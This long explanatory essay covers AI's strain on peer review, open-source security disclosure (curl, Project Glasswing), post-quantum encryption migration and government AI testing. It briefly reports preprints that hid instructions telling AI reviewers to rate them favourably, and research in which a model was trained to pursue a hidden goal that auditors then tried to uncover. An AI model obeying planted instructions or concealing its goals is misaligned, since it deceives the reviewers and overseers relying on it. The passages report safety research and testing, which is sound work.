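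Judging candidates on three papers is a better form of rationing than limiting submissions. Candidates can publish as much as they like, but a fourth paper doesn't help them in the job market, and the committee has time to read the three that count. Similar rules already work elsewhere. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts reports that many European hiring committees ask for three papers and that German and Dutch funders also judge applicants on a short selection. The proposal's weak point is that committees may not read even the selected papers. As a department chair, Fortnow asked candidates to upload a single paper and was not sure that anyone always read it.

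### AI as a reviewer

AI could also help to review papers, but conferences disagree about whether to allow it. STOC lets reviewers use language models to check correctness and search for earlier work, provided that they form their own judgment and disclose what they did. Submissions are now public, so reviewers no longer break confidentiality by giving a paper to a model. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, forbids reviewers to generate reviews with a language model and may reject offenders' own papers.

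The best controlled evidence comes from ICLR 2025. In *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (2025), Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly selected more than 20,000 of the conference's reviews and had an AI system comment on them. The system pointed out vague criticisms, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks, and reviewers could ignore its comments. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews, lengthening them by 80 words on average. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative.

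The experiment was large and randomised, so it is good evidence that AI can make reviews clearer. It does not show that reviewers caught more errors, which is what the organisers of an overloaded conference most need to know. Repeating the 1998 trial with AI would test this. Organisers would plant errors in papers, assign the papers at random to people working alone, people with AI and AI alone, and count the errors found and the false alarms. They would have to repeat the trial for new models, since a result from early 2025 is a poor guide to what models can do now.

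Some authors would try to manipulate even an accurate AI reviewer. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints with hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. Software can strip out hidden text, but authors can also learn which arguments a widely used model tends to accept. If a conference relied on one model, every author could tailor their paper to it.

*A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) proposes that AI referees do only factual checks, while people judge a paper's worth. It also proposes sorting papers into tracks by how much AI contributed. The first idea is sound, because an author can dispute a factual check by pointing to the relevant line. The second depends on honest disclosure, and authors will be less honest once their answer affects which track their paper enters.

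### What a proof checker verifies

Mathematicians can automate factual checks without relying on a language model's judgment by using a proof checker, a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language. The best-known proof checker is Lean. A simple theorem, that the sum of two even numbers is even, shows how proof checking works.

1. Someone writes the definitions. A whole number *n* is even if there is a whole number *k* such that *n* = *k* + *k*.
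2. They write the theorem in the same language: for all whole numbers *m* and *n*, if *m* is even and *n* is even, then *m* + *n* is even.
3. A person or an AI writes the proof. Since *m* is even, it equals *a* + *a* for some *a*, and likewise *n* equals *b* + *b*. The proof offers *a* + *b* as the number that makes *m* + *n* even.
4. Lean's core, a fairly small program called the kernel, checks every step. Here it has to confirm that (*a* + *a*) + (*b* + *b*) equals (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*), using rules of arithmetic that it has already accepted. If a step is missing or wrong, it rejects the proof.

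Lean's kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so sounding confident doesn't help an AI's proof pass. Readers can also use Lean to list any assumptions the proof relies on.

People still have to check that the definitions and the theorem mean what they should. Suppose somebody mistakenly defines an even number as any *n* for which there is a *k* such that *n* = *k*. Every whole number is now "even". The theorem is still true, and Lean will accept a proof of it, but it is no longer about even numbers. A reader would catch this mistake at once, but similar ones are harder to spot in a research theorem, which may rest on dozens of definitions, some of them new.

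Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers this a bigger concern than bugs in Lean, though he expects people to find some bugs. He cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who argue that a Lean formalisation did not correspond to the ordinary-language proof. How much that matters depends on where the two differ. If the formal statement is right and only the proofs differ, the theorem is still true, but the written proof may have a hole in it. If the statement differs, Lean has verified a different theorem.

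Proof checkers save referees a great deal of time without lowering the standard, because referees can check the statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than checking a long proof. Referees still have to judge whether the theorem is new or interesting. Proof checkers can't help much with a drug trial or a survey, where the doubts are mostly about what happened in the world.

### The Unique Games proof

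On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to a hard problem. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002, and it became a central problem in theoretical computer science.

One such problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that researchers have failed to solve quickly. A fast algorithm from the 1990s always finds a division with at least about 87.8% of the maximum possible number of links between the groups. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is also NP-hard.

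The proof came with a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the day after the release, almost nobody had understood any of the 372 proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for much of her career, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and it relied on a strange recursive construction unlike any she had seen. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what one central component was supposed to do, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

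People could use the theorem before they understood it. Someone who has spent years looking for an algorithm that guarantees 88% can stop once they know the theorem is true, because it means the search is almost certainly hopeless. But a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem, teach it or find a simpler version needs to know why it works. Moshkovitz still suspects that there is a proof using a more natural construction, and a Lean certificate for the existing proof does not settle whether there is.

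In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, the field had recognised the new knowledge and could apply some of it, but had assimilated very little. How long that lasts depends partly on how clearly the results are explained, which AI can also improve. Gasarch reports that Fortnow asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for a better-written version of the proof and got one. He expects people to read, understand and explain the results eventually, but repeats that each step will take time. Meanwhile, AI can produce more proofs that build on the ones nobody has understood yet.

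### Who pays for the limits

Proof checkers could let mathematicians loosen some of these limits. A conference could accept any number of papers with formally verified proofs, have specialists check the formal statements, and ask reviewers only to decide which results deserve attention. The reviewers' work would still grow with the number of submissions, and limiting papers per author may remain the only practical way to contain it. Laboratory science has no equivalent of proof checkers such as Lean, so it will need limits for longer.

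For 2027, ICLR allows most authors to submit 20 papers but allows only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. The one-paper limit targets newcomers, whom a limit on prolific authors would miss, but it also restricts the people AI might help most, such as capable outsiders with no famous colleagues. One paper is enough to get noticed, but peer review is erratic, and an established researcher gets 20 chances to have a paper accepted. A fairer rule might let newcomers submit a second paper if the first gets good reviews.

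arXiv could measure what its own limit costs without waiting for new data. It knows which papers before October 2026 were somebody's third or later submission of the month, and which of those its moderators rejected. If they rejected far more of these than of first and second submissions, the limit mostly blocks papers that were wasting their time. If the rates were similar, arXiv is turning away good work to save moderators' hours, and it would do better to recruit more moderators or test automated screening on the papers it has already judged.

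## Reporting and repairing software flaws found by AI

A security flaw in a widely used program can do harm if an attacker finds it before anyone has repaired it. AI has become very good at finding such flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). People still have to decide which findings matter and get repairs to users. With open-source software, which anyone may use and copy, much of that work falls to the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers.

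### One flaw in curl

curl is an open-source program that moves data across the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, thinks there are perhaps thirty billion copies of it, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Shortly before its October 2026 release, somebody reported a serious flaw in it, which now has the number CVE-2026-92392. The finder probably used AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months.

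Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes how curl handles a report of a security flaw. The finder sends the report privately to curl's security team, which had seven members in 2025. The team checks whether the problem is real, agrees on its severity with the finder and writes a repair. For a serious flaw, the team normally adds the repair to curl's public code only about 48 hours before the release, so that attackers have little time to study it. It warns the makers of open-source operating systems about a week before the release.

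The team rated this flaw "high", a rating it had given only twice since 2021, and brought the next release forward by a few weeks, according to Stenberg's blog archive, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026). The repaired version came out on October 14 and also fixed 21 lesser flaws. Users then had to install it, or wait for the company that had built curl into their device to do so.

The flaw's number comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which numbers publicly known flaws so that everyone can tell which one a warning refers to. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the list, but many projects, including curl, assign numbers to their own flaws. In the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), NIST's analysts can then add a severity score, the affected products and links to repairs, as eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges*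 (2026) explains. Companies that run thousands of programs use these details to decide what to fix first.

| Step | Who does it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Researchers, companies and hobbyists, now mostly with AI | The finder or an AI company |
| Checking the report and writing a repair | The maintainers | At curl, partly companies that buy support contracts; at many projects, nobody |
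| Assigning a CVE number | The project itself, or another authorised body | Whoever assigns it; the US government funds MITRE |
| Analysing the flaw for the NVD | NIST | The US government |
| Installing the repair | Users, and companies that build the software into products | The same people |

AI has made finding possible software flaws much cheaper than checking them. In slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would take about $128,000 worth of security engineers' time, not including repairs.

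### The CVE list and the NVD

The NVD was struggling before AI began finding flaws in bulk. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST never cleared the backlog that began to build up in early 2024. Its analysts processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind, according to NIST (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, telling a conference, "Our ability to keep up is just not there".

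The CVE list nearly lost its funding in April 2025. MITRE warned that its government contract was about to expire, and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended it for eleven months at the last moment. A year later, Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) described renewed uncertainty about the programme.

On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to be using and flaws in software that federal agencies use or that the government has defined as critical, according to SecurityWeek (2026). The others still appear in the database, but NIST analyses them only if somebody asks and its staff have time. It also moved backlogged flaws from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category and stopped routinely scoring the severity of flaws that the submitter had already scored.

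This is triage, and NIST has been open about it. Its priorities are reasonable, but prioritizing flaws that attackers are already using helps only after the attacks have started, and NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. Relying on submitters' scores is also risky, because a company scoring a flaw in its own product has a reason to understate the severity.

NIST could hardly have kept up under the old policy. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 93,450 new CVEs for the year as of November 9, 2026, more than twice as many as NIST analysed in all of 2025. Large companies can buy the missing analysis from firms such as VulnCheck or Tenable, which keeps its own database, but small organisations that relied on NIST's free database are worse off.

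### False reports, then true ones

curl's maintainers first had trouble with AI because of reports that were simply false. Stenberg's slides dissect one in which the faulty function did not exist and the crash never happened. The maintainers had to investigate each claim before they could dismiss it. curl had been offering rewards for finding flaws, which gave people a reason to send in whatever a chatbot produced, and on February 1, 2026, it stopped paying them.

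False reports had practically disappeared by the spring. Ending the rewards may have helped, but the rapid improvement in AI models probably mattered more, because people soon sent more reports than ever without being paid. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) named the new period.

In September 2025 curl was receiving three or four reports a week. Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) records more than one a day by May 2026, and his newsletter of October 24, 2026 records about ten a day during one bad week in October. Accurate reports each take hours to days to handle, longer than false ones, and several people often report the same flaw because they run the same tools. Stenberg, who already worked 50-hour weeks, was spending nearly all his time on the reports in May, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. He argued that he could not ignore the reports because many of the flaws were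 real. His slides list about thirty other projects with the same problem, including Firefox and the Linux kernel.

In July 2026 the maintainers took a month off from security reports. They caught up on other work, felt much better, and knew of no attack resulting from the pause. The absence of known attacks is weak evidence that the pause was safe, since attackers don't announce what they have found, and Stenberg said it was too early to know. The pause also did not reduce the number of reports in the autumn.

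Since October 26, curl has asked finders to report all but the most serious flaws in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw, but it also lets outsiders help check reports and repairs. The maintainers were able to quickly rate over 90% of recent submissions below "high", so the change covers most of their work. The risk seems acceptable for minor flaws, though curl will benefit only if enough outsiders help.

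Curl's maintainers are also getting stricter about what counts as a security flaw. AI tools often find flaws that appear only under strange combinations of settings that no real program would use, and the maintainers increasingly treat these as ordinary bugs. But they can't dismiss every minor flaw, because the CVE programme has an appeals process through which another body can assign a CVE number if they refuse. Anyone who suspects the maintainers of lowering their standards can now read the reports and challenge their decisions.

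### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public. The launch partners used the model on their own systems, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. It expanded the project further in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*).

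The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older model. But Anthropic has not published how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have repaired.

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, and outsiders can follow the results of these scans. The May figures for reports and repairs are from the dashboard as quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the later figures are from Anthropic (2026).

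| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the first results suspicious and complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Part of Anthropic's explanation was that maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained.

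That explanation is now weaker. Even if all 629 repairs were for flaws reported by May, they would cover only about 39% of those flaws after more than five months. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce and the May total probably included duplicates, but most of the needed repairs still haven't been made.

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, compares 217 repairs with all 37,966 findings, which makes the results look worse. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traces the 217 to a narrower category in Anthropic's records and points out that Anthropic also counts repairs by maintainers who never answered its report. In addition, Anthropic had reported only about one finding in seven, and maintainers cannot repair flaws that nobody has told them about.

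Anthropic also has a backlog. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of those had been sent to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates. Anthropic says it has not reported many others because it lacks the capacity, which leaves maintainers unaware of real flaws in their software. It had sent another 3,225 reports without the outside check, in some cases because maintainers asked for them.

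The firms' confirmation rate of 94.2% sounds much better than curl's results. In November, Anthropic's opt-in scanner sent curl reports of 45 supposed security flaws in one email. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as security flaws, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and one report was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

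In 41 of 45 cases the tool found something that needed fixing, but it usually misclassified the flaw as a security problem. The firms' rate is also an incomplete measure of how useful their confirmed findings are, because it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. curl is unusually well checked, so scans of neglected software may find worse problems. Anthropic could save maintainers time by separately reporting flaws that are probably ordinary bugs, as it did with 23 others in the same email.

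Repairs go much faster when the code's owners are paid to fix it. In the three weeks before Anthropic's May report, businesses used one of the company's publicly available models to repair over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. By then, open-source maintainers had repaired 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, and some had asked the company to slow down.

Companies have begun to help pay for open-source repairs. Poireault (2026) reported in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* that the project had repaired 400 flaws by October. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations through Glasswing and has since offered $35 million in credits for using its models, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. TNW (2026) reports that the credits will go partly towards repairing flaws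 and automating repairs.

Stenberg asks for money to employ developers, but credits pay for more AI. AI can do part of the developers' work, and some of its proposed repairs to curl were almost exactly right. But maintainers can usually write a repair quickly once they understand the problem. They spend most of their time deciding whether a report matters, and the models are still weak at that. Until the models improve, $4 million in cash may help maintainers more than its size suggests.

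### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Some attackers used cheap open-weight models. The Centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

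Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches by intruders in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Investigators suspect AI was used in many of the cases, but the number of reports is an imperfect measure of attacks because a single break-in at a shared supplier can affect many organisations.

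Glasswing had given defenders about five months before the rise began, but its effect on the attacks is hard to judge. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, and considers this a sign that the findings matter little. The low number could equally mean that maintainers repaired the flaws in time. It fits the Centre's account that attackers mostly succeeded by using familiar methods against organisations that had neglected basic precautions.

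Those precautions include installing updates promptly, requiring more than a password to log in, and keeping records that reveal an intrusion. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI has shortened the time between the first public hint of a flaw and an attack, so projects must release repairs faster. Those repairs protect users only after they install them.

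Even a careful organisation can find it difficult to install repairs. In August, staff at a large US power company asked Stenberg for help after their scanner flagged an old copy of curl's code on their Windows computers for several known flaws. The repairs already existed, but another application had installed that copy and could have crashed if the staff replaced it with the wrong version. Only the application's developer could safely update the copy, and the power company first had to find out who that was.

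## Replacing encryption that has been weakened

The flaw in curl was a mistake in one program, and its maintainers could correct the code. Encryption can fail even when every program that uses it works as intended, because somebody finds a faster way to solve the mathematical problem behind it. In December 2026, American officials announced that AI companies had discovered such methods. The owners of affected systems have to replace the encryption itself, because correcting the code does not help.

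### Why one discovery affects so many systems

When a browser first connects to a bank, the two computers have to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone may be watching. They do this with public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. In RSA, invented in the 1970s, the easy direction is multiplying two prime numbers, such as 53 and 61 to get 3,233. Nobody has publicly shown a way to find the two prime factors of a typical RSA number, which has more than 600 digits. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and needs much shorter keys. Both systems can also produce digital signatures, which show that a message or a software update came from the holder of a particular key.

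Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. People trust RSA largely because mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years without finding a method fast enough to break it, as the computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). If someone found such a method, every copy of RSA would become weaker at once, including those on perfectly maintained computers.

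Replacing an algorithm takes many steps. Cryptographers have to agree on a new one, and a standards body has to specify it exactly so that different companies' products can communicate. Developers then build it into browsers, servers and chips. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites by signing their certificates, have to issue new ones. A website cannot drop the old algorithm until nearly all its visitors can use the new one.

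Manufacturers often build a key into a device's hardware so that the device can recognise genuine software updates, and in some devices this key can never be changed. The NSA, the American agency that protects classified networks and breaks other countries' codes, warns that owners may have to replace such devices. Many organisations also have no list of where they use encryption, so the agency tells them to start by making one.

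Replacing encryption can be slow. In 2005 the NSA urged organisations to move from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later some still had not moved, and the NSA, now worried about quantum computers, advised them to save their money for the move to quantum-resistant encryption.

### SHA-1, from 2005 to 2030

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, in this case 160 bits. Digital signatures depend on hash functions because a computer signs the fingerprint rather than the whole file. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a dangerous file with the same fingerprint, called a collision, a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the dangerous one.

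Collisions must exist, since there are more possible files than fingerprints, but they should be impossible to find in practice. An attacker trying files at random would need about 2⁸⁰ attempts to find a SHA-1 collision. In February 2005 the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues announced a method that needed fewer than 2⁶⁹, reducing the work by a factor of about 2,000. The attack was still too expensive for anyone to carry out, but cryptographers expected the method to improve.

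NIST had published a stronger family of hash functions, SHA-2, in 2002, so a replacement was ready before the weakness became public. In 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010, and later extended the deadline to the end of 2013. Websites had little reason to hurry, because Windows XP, then the most common operating system, could not handle SHA-2 certificates until an update in 2008. A site that switched early would have turned away customers who had not installed the update.

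Delays in replacing an older hash function, MD5, left systems open to attack. Wang's team had published MD5 collisions in 2004. In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, spying software that had spread in the Middle East with a forged Microsoft signature. Its makers had forged the signature with an MD5 collision, which they found using a method nobody had published.

Browser makers finally forced the change on the web. In 2014 Google announced that Chrome would start warning users about sites with SHA-1 certificates, and the industry agreed to issue no new ones from January 2016. The payment company Worldpay still needed an exception because about 10,000 card terminals could not use the replacement. Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in January 2017.

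A few weeks later, researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, which had taken about 2⁶³ calculations to produce. Someone soon added both files to the code archive of WebKit, the software behind Apple's browser, and the archive stopped working because it relied on SHA-1 to tell files apart. In 2020 two other researchers demonstrated a more dangerous kind of collision, which let them impersonate someone in an email encryption system. They estimated that repeating it would cost about $45,000.

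In 2022 NIST set a deadline of December 31, 2030, for removing SHA-1 from all federal systems, 25 years after Wang's announcement. Many of the remaining uses do not depend on collisions being hard to find, so the delay is less serious than it sounds. The web's twelve-year move away from SHA-1 is better evidence of how slow replacement can be. A replacement was ready, the warning was public and the attack improved slowly, yet the web finished the change only weeks before the first collision was published.

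### NIST's search for new algorithms

The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than an ordinary computer, could break RSA. The same approach works against elliptic curves. No such computer existed in 2016, when NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to propose post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. NIST received 82 proposals by the November 2017 deadline and accepted 69 as complete. Cryptographers then spent years publicly trying to break one another's proposals.

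Researchers broke many of the proposals, some very late. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, showed that he could break one version of Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. That July NIST chose four algorithms to standardise and kept four others for further study. One of those four others was SIKE, which was designed to resist quantum computers and had survived more than four years of examination. Before the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack that recovered a SIKE key in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary computer. Their method used a theorem from 1997 that specialists in encryption had overlooked.

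In August 2024, NIST published its first three standards for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM lets computers agree on keys, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. The security of both depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, in hundreds of dimensions. The third, SLH-DSA, produces signatures that are larger and take longer to create, but its security depends only on hash functions. In 2025 NIST also chose a backup for ML-KEM based on different mathematics.

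The competition took nearly eight years, but a faster one might have made SIKE or Rainbow a standard. Companies would then have built it into their products and had to replace it when it was broken.

Governments have set dates for moving to the new standards. The federal deadlines below come from a June 2026 executive order, as reported in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The purchasing rule and Google's target come from *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), and the British date comes from *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

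| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | from January 1, 2027 |
| Google's own systems | 2029 |
| Britain's highest-priority systems | end of 2030 |
| The most important US federal systems, for agreeing on keys | 2030 |
| The most important US federal systems, for signatures | 2031 |
| All other US federal systems | 2035 |

Otto reports that the order moved the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. The 2030 date probably applies only to the most important systems, since Matishak and Martin give separate dates for those and for the rest.

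### Mosca's rule

A deadline of 2035 may sound safe if nobody can break the encryption before then. But an attacker can copy encrypted data today, store it and read it once a method exists. The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple rule for this problem. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to migrate, and *z* the years until somebody can break the encryption. Data is exposed if

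*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital has to keep its records secret for 10 years, needs 7 years to migrate to new encryption, and expects its current encryption to last 12. The last records it encrypts the old way, at the end of year 7, have to stay secret until year 17, but an attacker with a copy can read them from year 12, five years too early. Records encrypted in the first two years are safe, because they no longer need to be secret by year 12.

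The table shows how many years the hospital is exposed by if *z* falls, and how much a faster migration helps.

| Years until the encryption fails | Exposed by, with a 7-year migration | Exposed by, with a 2-year migration |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 13 | 8 |

If attackers are 12 years from breaking its current encryption, the hospital could protect its records by migrating within two years. If a discovery cuts the 12 years to four, an attacker who copied a record today could read it from year 4, six years too early, even if the hospital switched tomorrow. Under its original seven-year plan, the hospital would also spend three years sending new records under encryption that attackers could already break.

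The rule does not help anyone estimate *z*, the number people disagree about most. It also applies only to secrets. A forged signature does harm only while somebody still accepts the old algorithm, so for signatures it is enough to retire that algorithm in time. But the rule does explain why intelligence agencies worry earlier than shops do. According to SMBlog, the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, so with a seven-year migration, the encryption protecting them would have to last at least 82 years.

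### The disclosures of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. In a statement the same day, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA said the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, also urged organisations to switch as soon as possible.

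Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery the next day. Martin reports that its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The Centre kept its 2030 deadline. Whitehouse stressed that meeting it was not optional and that organisations could no longer excuse delay by arguing that quantum computers might never arrive.

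Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on December 5 that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. Both plan to migrate their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said NIST's post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. This matters because Anthropic had published a different, theoretical result on November 30 about the lattices behind two of those standards. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) explains that larger keys strengthen the standards less than expected, but only at impractically large sizes and against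 a quantum computer.

Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms the secret findings affect. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, thinks that the most common elliptic curves, which have 256-bit keys, are probably broken or much weaker than believed. In an analysis quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he starts from the algorithms the NSA told operators to remove and reasons that the attack must work on ordinary computers, since a better quantum method would be no great threat without a quantum computer to run it. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, a source that the security expert Bruce Schneier considers reliable told him that one of these curves was broken.

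This is plausible but unconfirmed. Matishak and Martin point out that none of the listed algorithms is currently approved for national security systems, so the NSA could have told operators to remove them anyway. The agency still accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, which suggests AI has not made factoring much easier. Yet Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare was among those briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. If Valsorda is right, organisations that ignored the NSA's advice in 2005 and stayed with RSA may be safer for now than those that followed it.

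### Secrecy and preparation

When a replacement takes years, an organisation with a thousand systems has to decide which to change first, and it cannot do that well if the weak algorithms are kept secret. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade that takes important systems down, and complains that NIST (2026), which sets the civilian standards, named no algorithms. NIST did say that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it plans to publish earlier retirement dates for the old ones.

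The companies have good reason to withhold their methods, because an attacker could use them long before most organisations had finished migrating. But two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, so others probably can too, and secrecy will not protect systems for many years. Naming the affected algorithms without publishing the methods would be a reasonable compromise, though attackers would then know where to look. The NSA has a conflict of interest, much as the AEC did, because it protects American systems and breaks foreign ones. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret, which nobody without access to classified information can answer.

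The world was much better prepared than it might have been, because NIST began its competition without proof that anyone would ever build a large quantum computer. If it had waited until December 2026 and worked at the same pace, its first standards would have come out in August 2034. ML-KEM already protects a great deal of traffic, and Whitehouse put the share of British internet traffic with post-quantum protection at about 70%. Most users got this protection through automatic updates to their browsers and online services.

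NIST was also lucky. It was preparing for quantum computers, but its new standards also help after the AI discovery because they use different mathematics. AI could have found a serious weakness in lattices first. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's advice because the new algorithms are relatively young. Many browsers reduce this risk by combining ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, so an attacker has to break both.

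NIST's backup algorithms also help, but only in systems that can switch to them. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* advises organisations to plan for such changes because cryptography is developing faster than organisations are used to. The NSA wants new equipment to have spare memory and processing power for future algorithms. This raises the price of every device, including those that never need the extra capacity, but it is usually cheaper than replacing the hardware, as it would have been for Worldpay's 10,000 terminals.

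## Government bodies that test advanced AI

Anthropic and OpenAI found the encryption weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and the US government learned of them because the companies chose to report them. Some governments also want to find out for themselves what new models can do. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023. The European Commission set up an AI Office in early 2024, which is the only one of the three bodies with legal power over AI companies.

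Much of their work is testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use them. They handle few cases compared with arXiv or curl. By March 2026 the British institute had tested more than 30 models, roughly one a month. But each model is expensive to test, and the next one soon replaces it.

### What testers need

Testers first need access to the model. If they can only type questions into the finished product, they learn what an ordinary user could get from it. To learn what the model itself can do, they need a version without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, because someone may later get around those safeguards. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) shows how much access matters. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine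 the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed.

Testers also need good tasks, and tasks go out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute, as the British body is now called, studies whether models can help with cyberattacks, copy themselves without permission, manipulate people or evade human control. In May 2026 it reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster. A test that was too hard for every model last year may not distinguish between this year's models.

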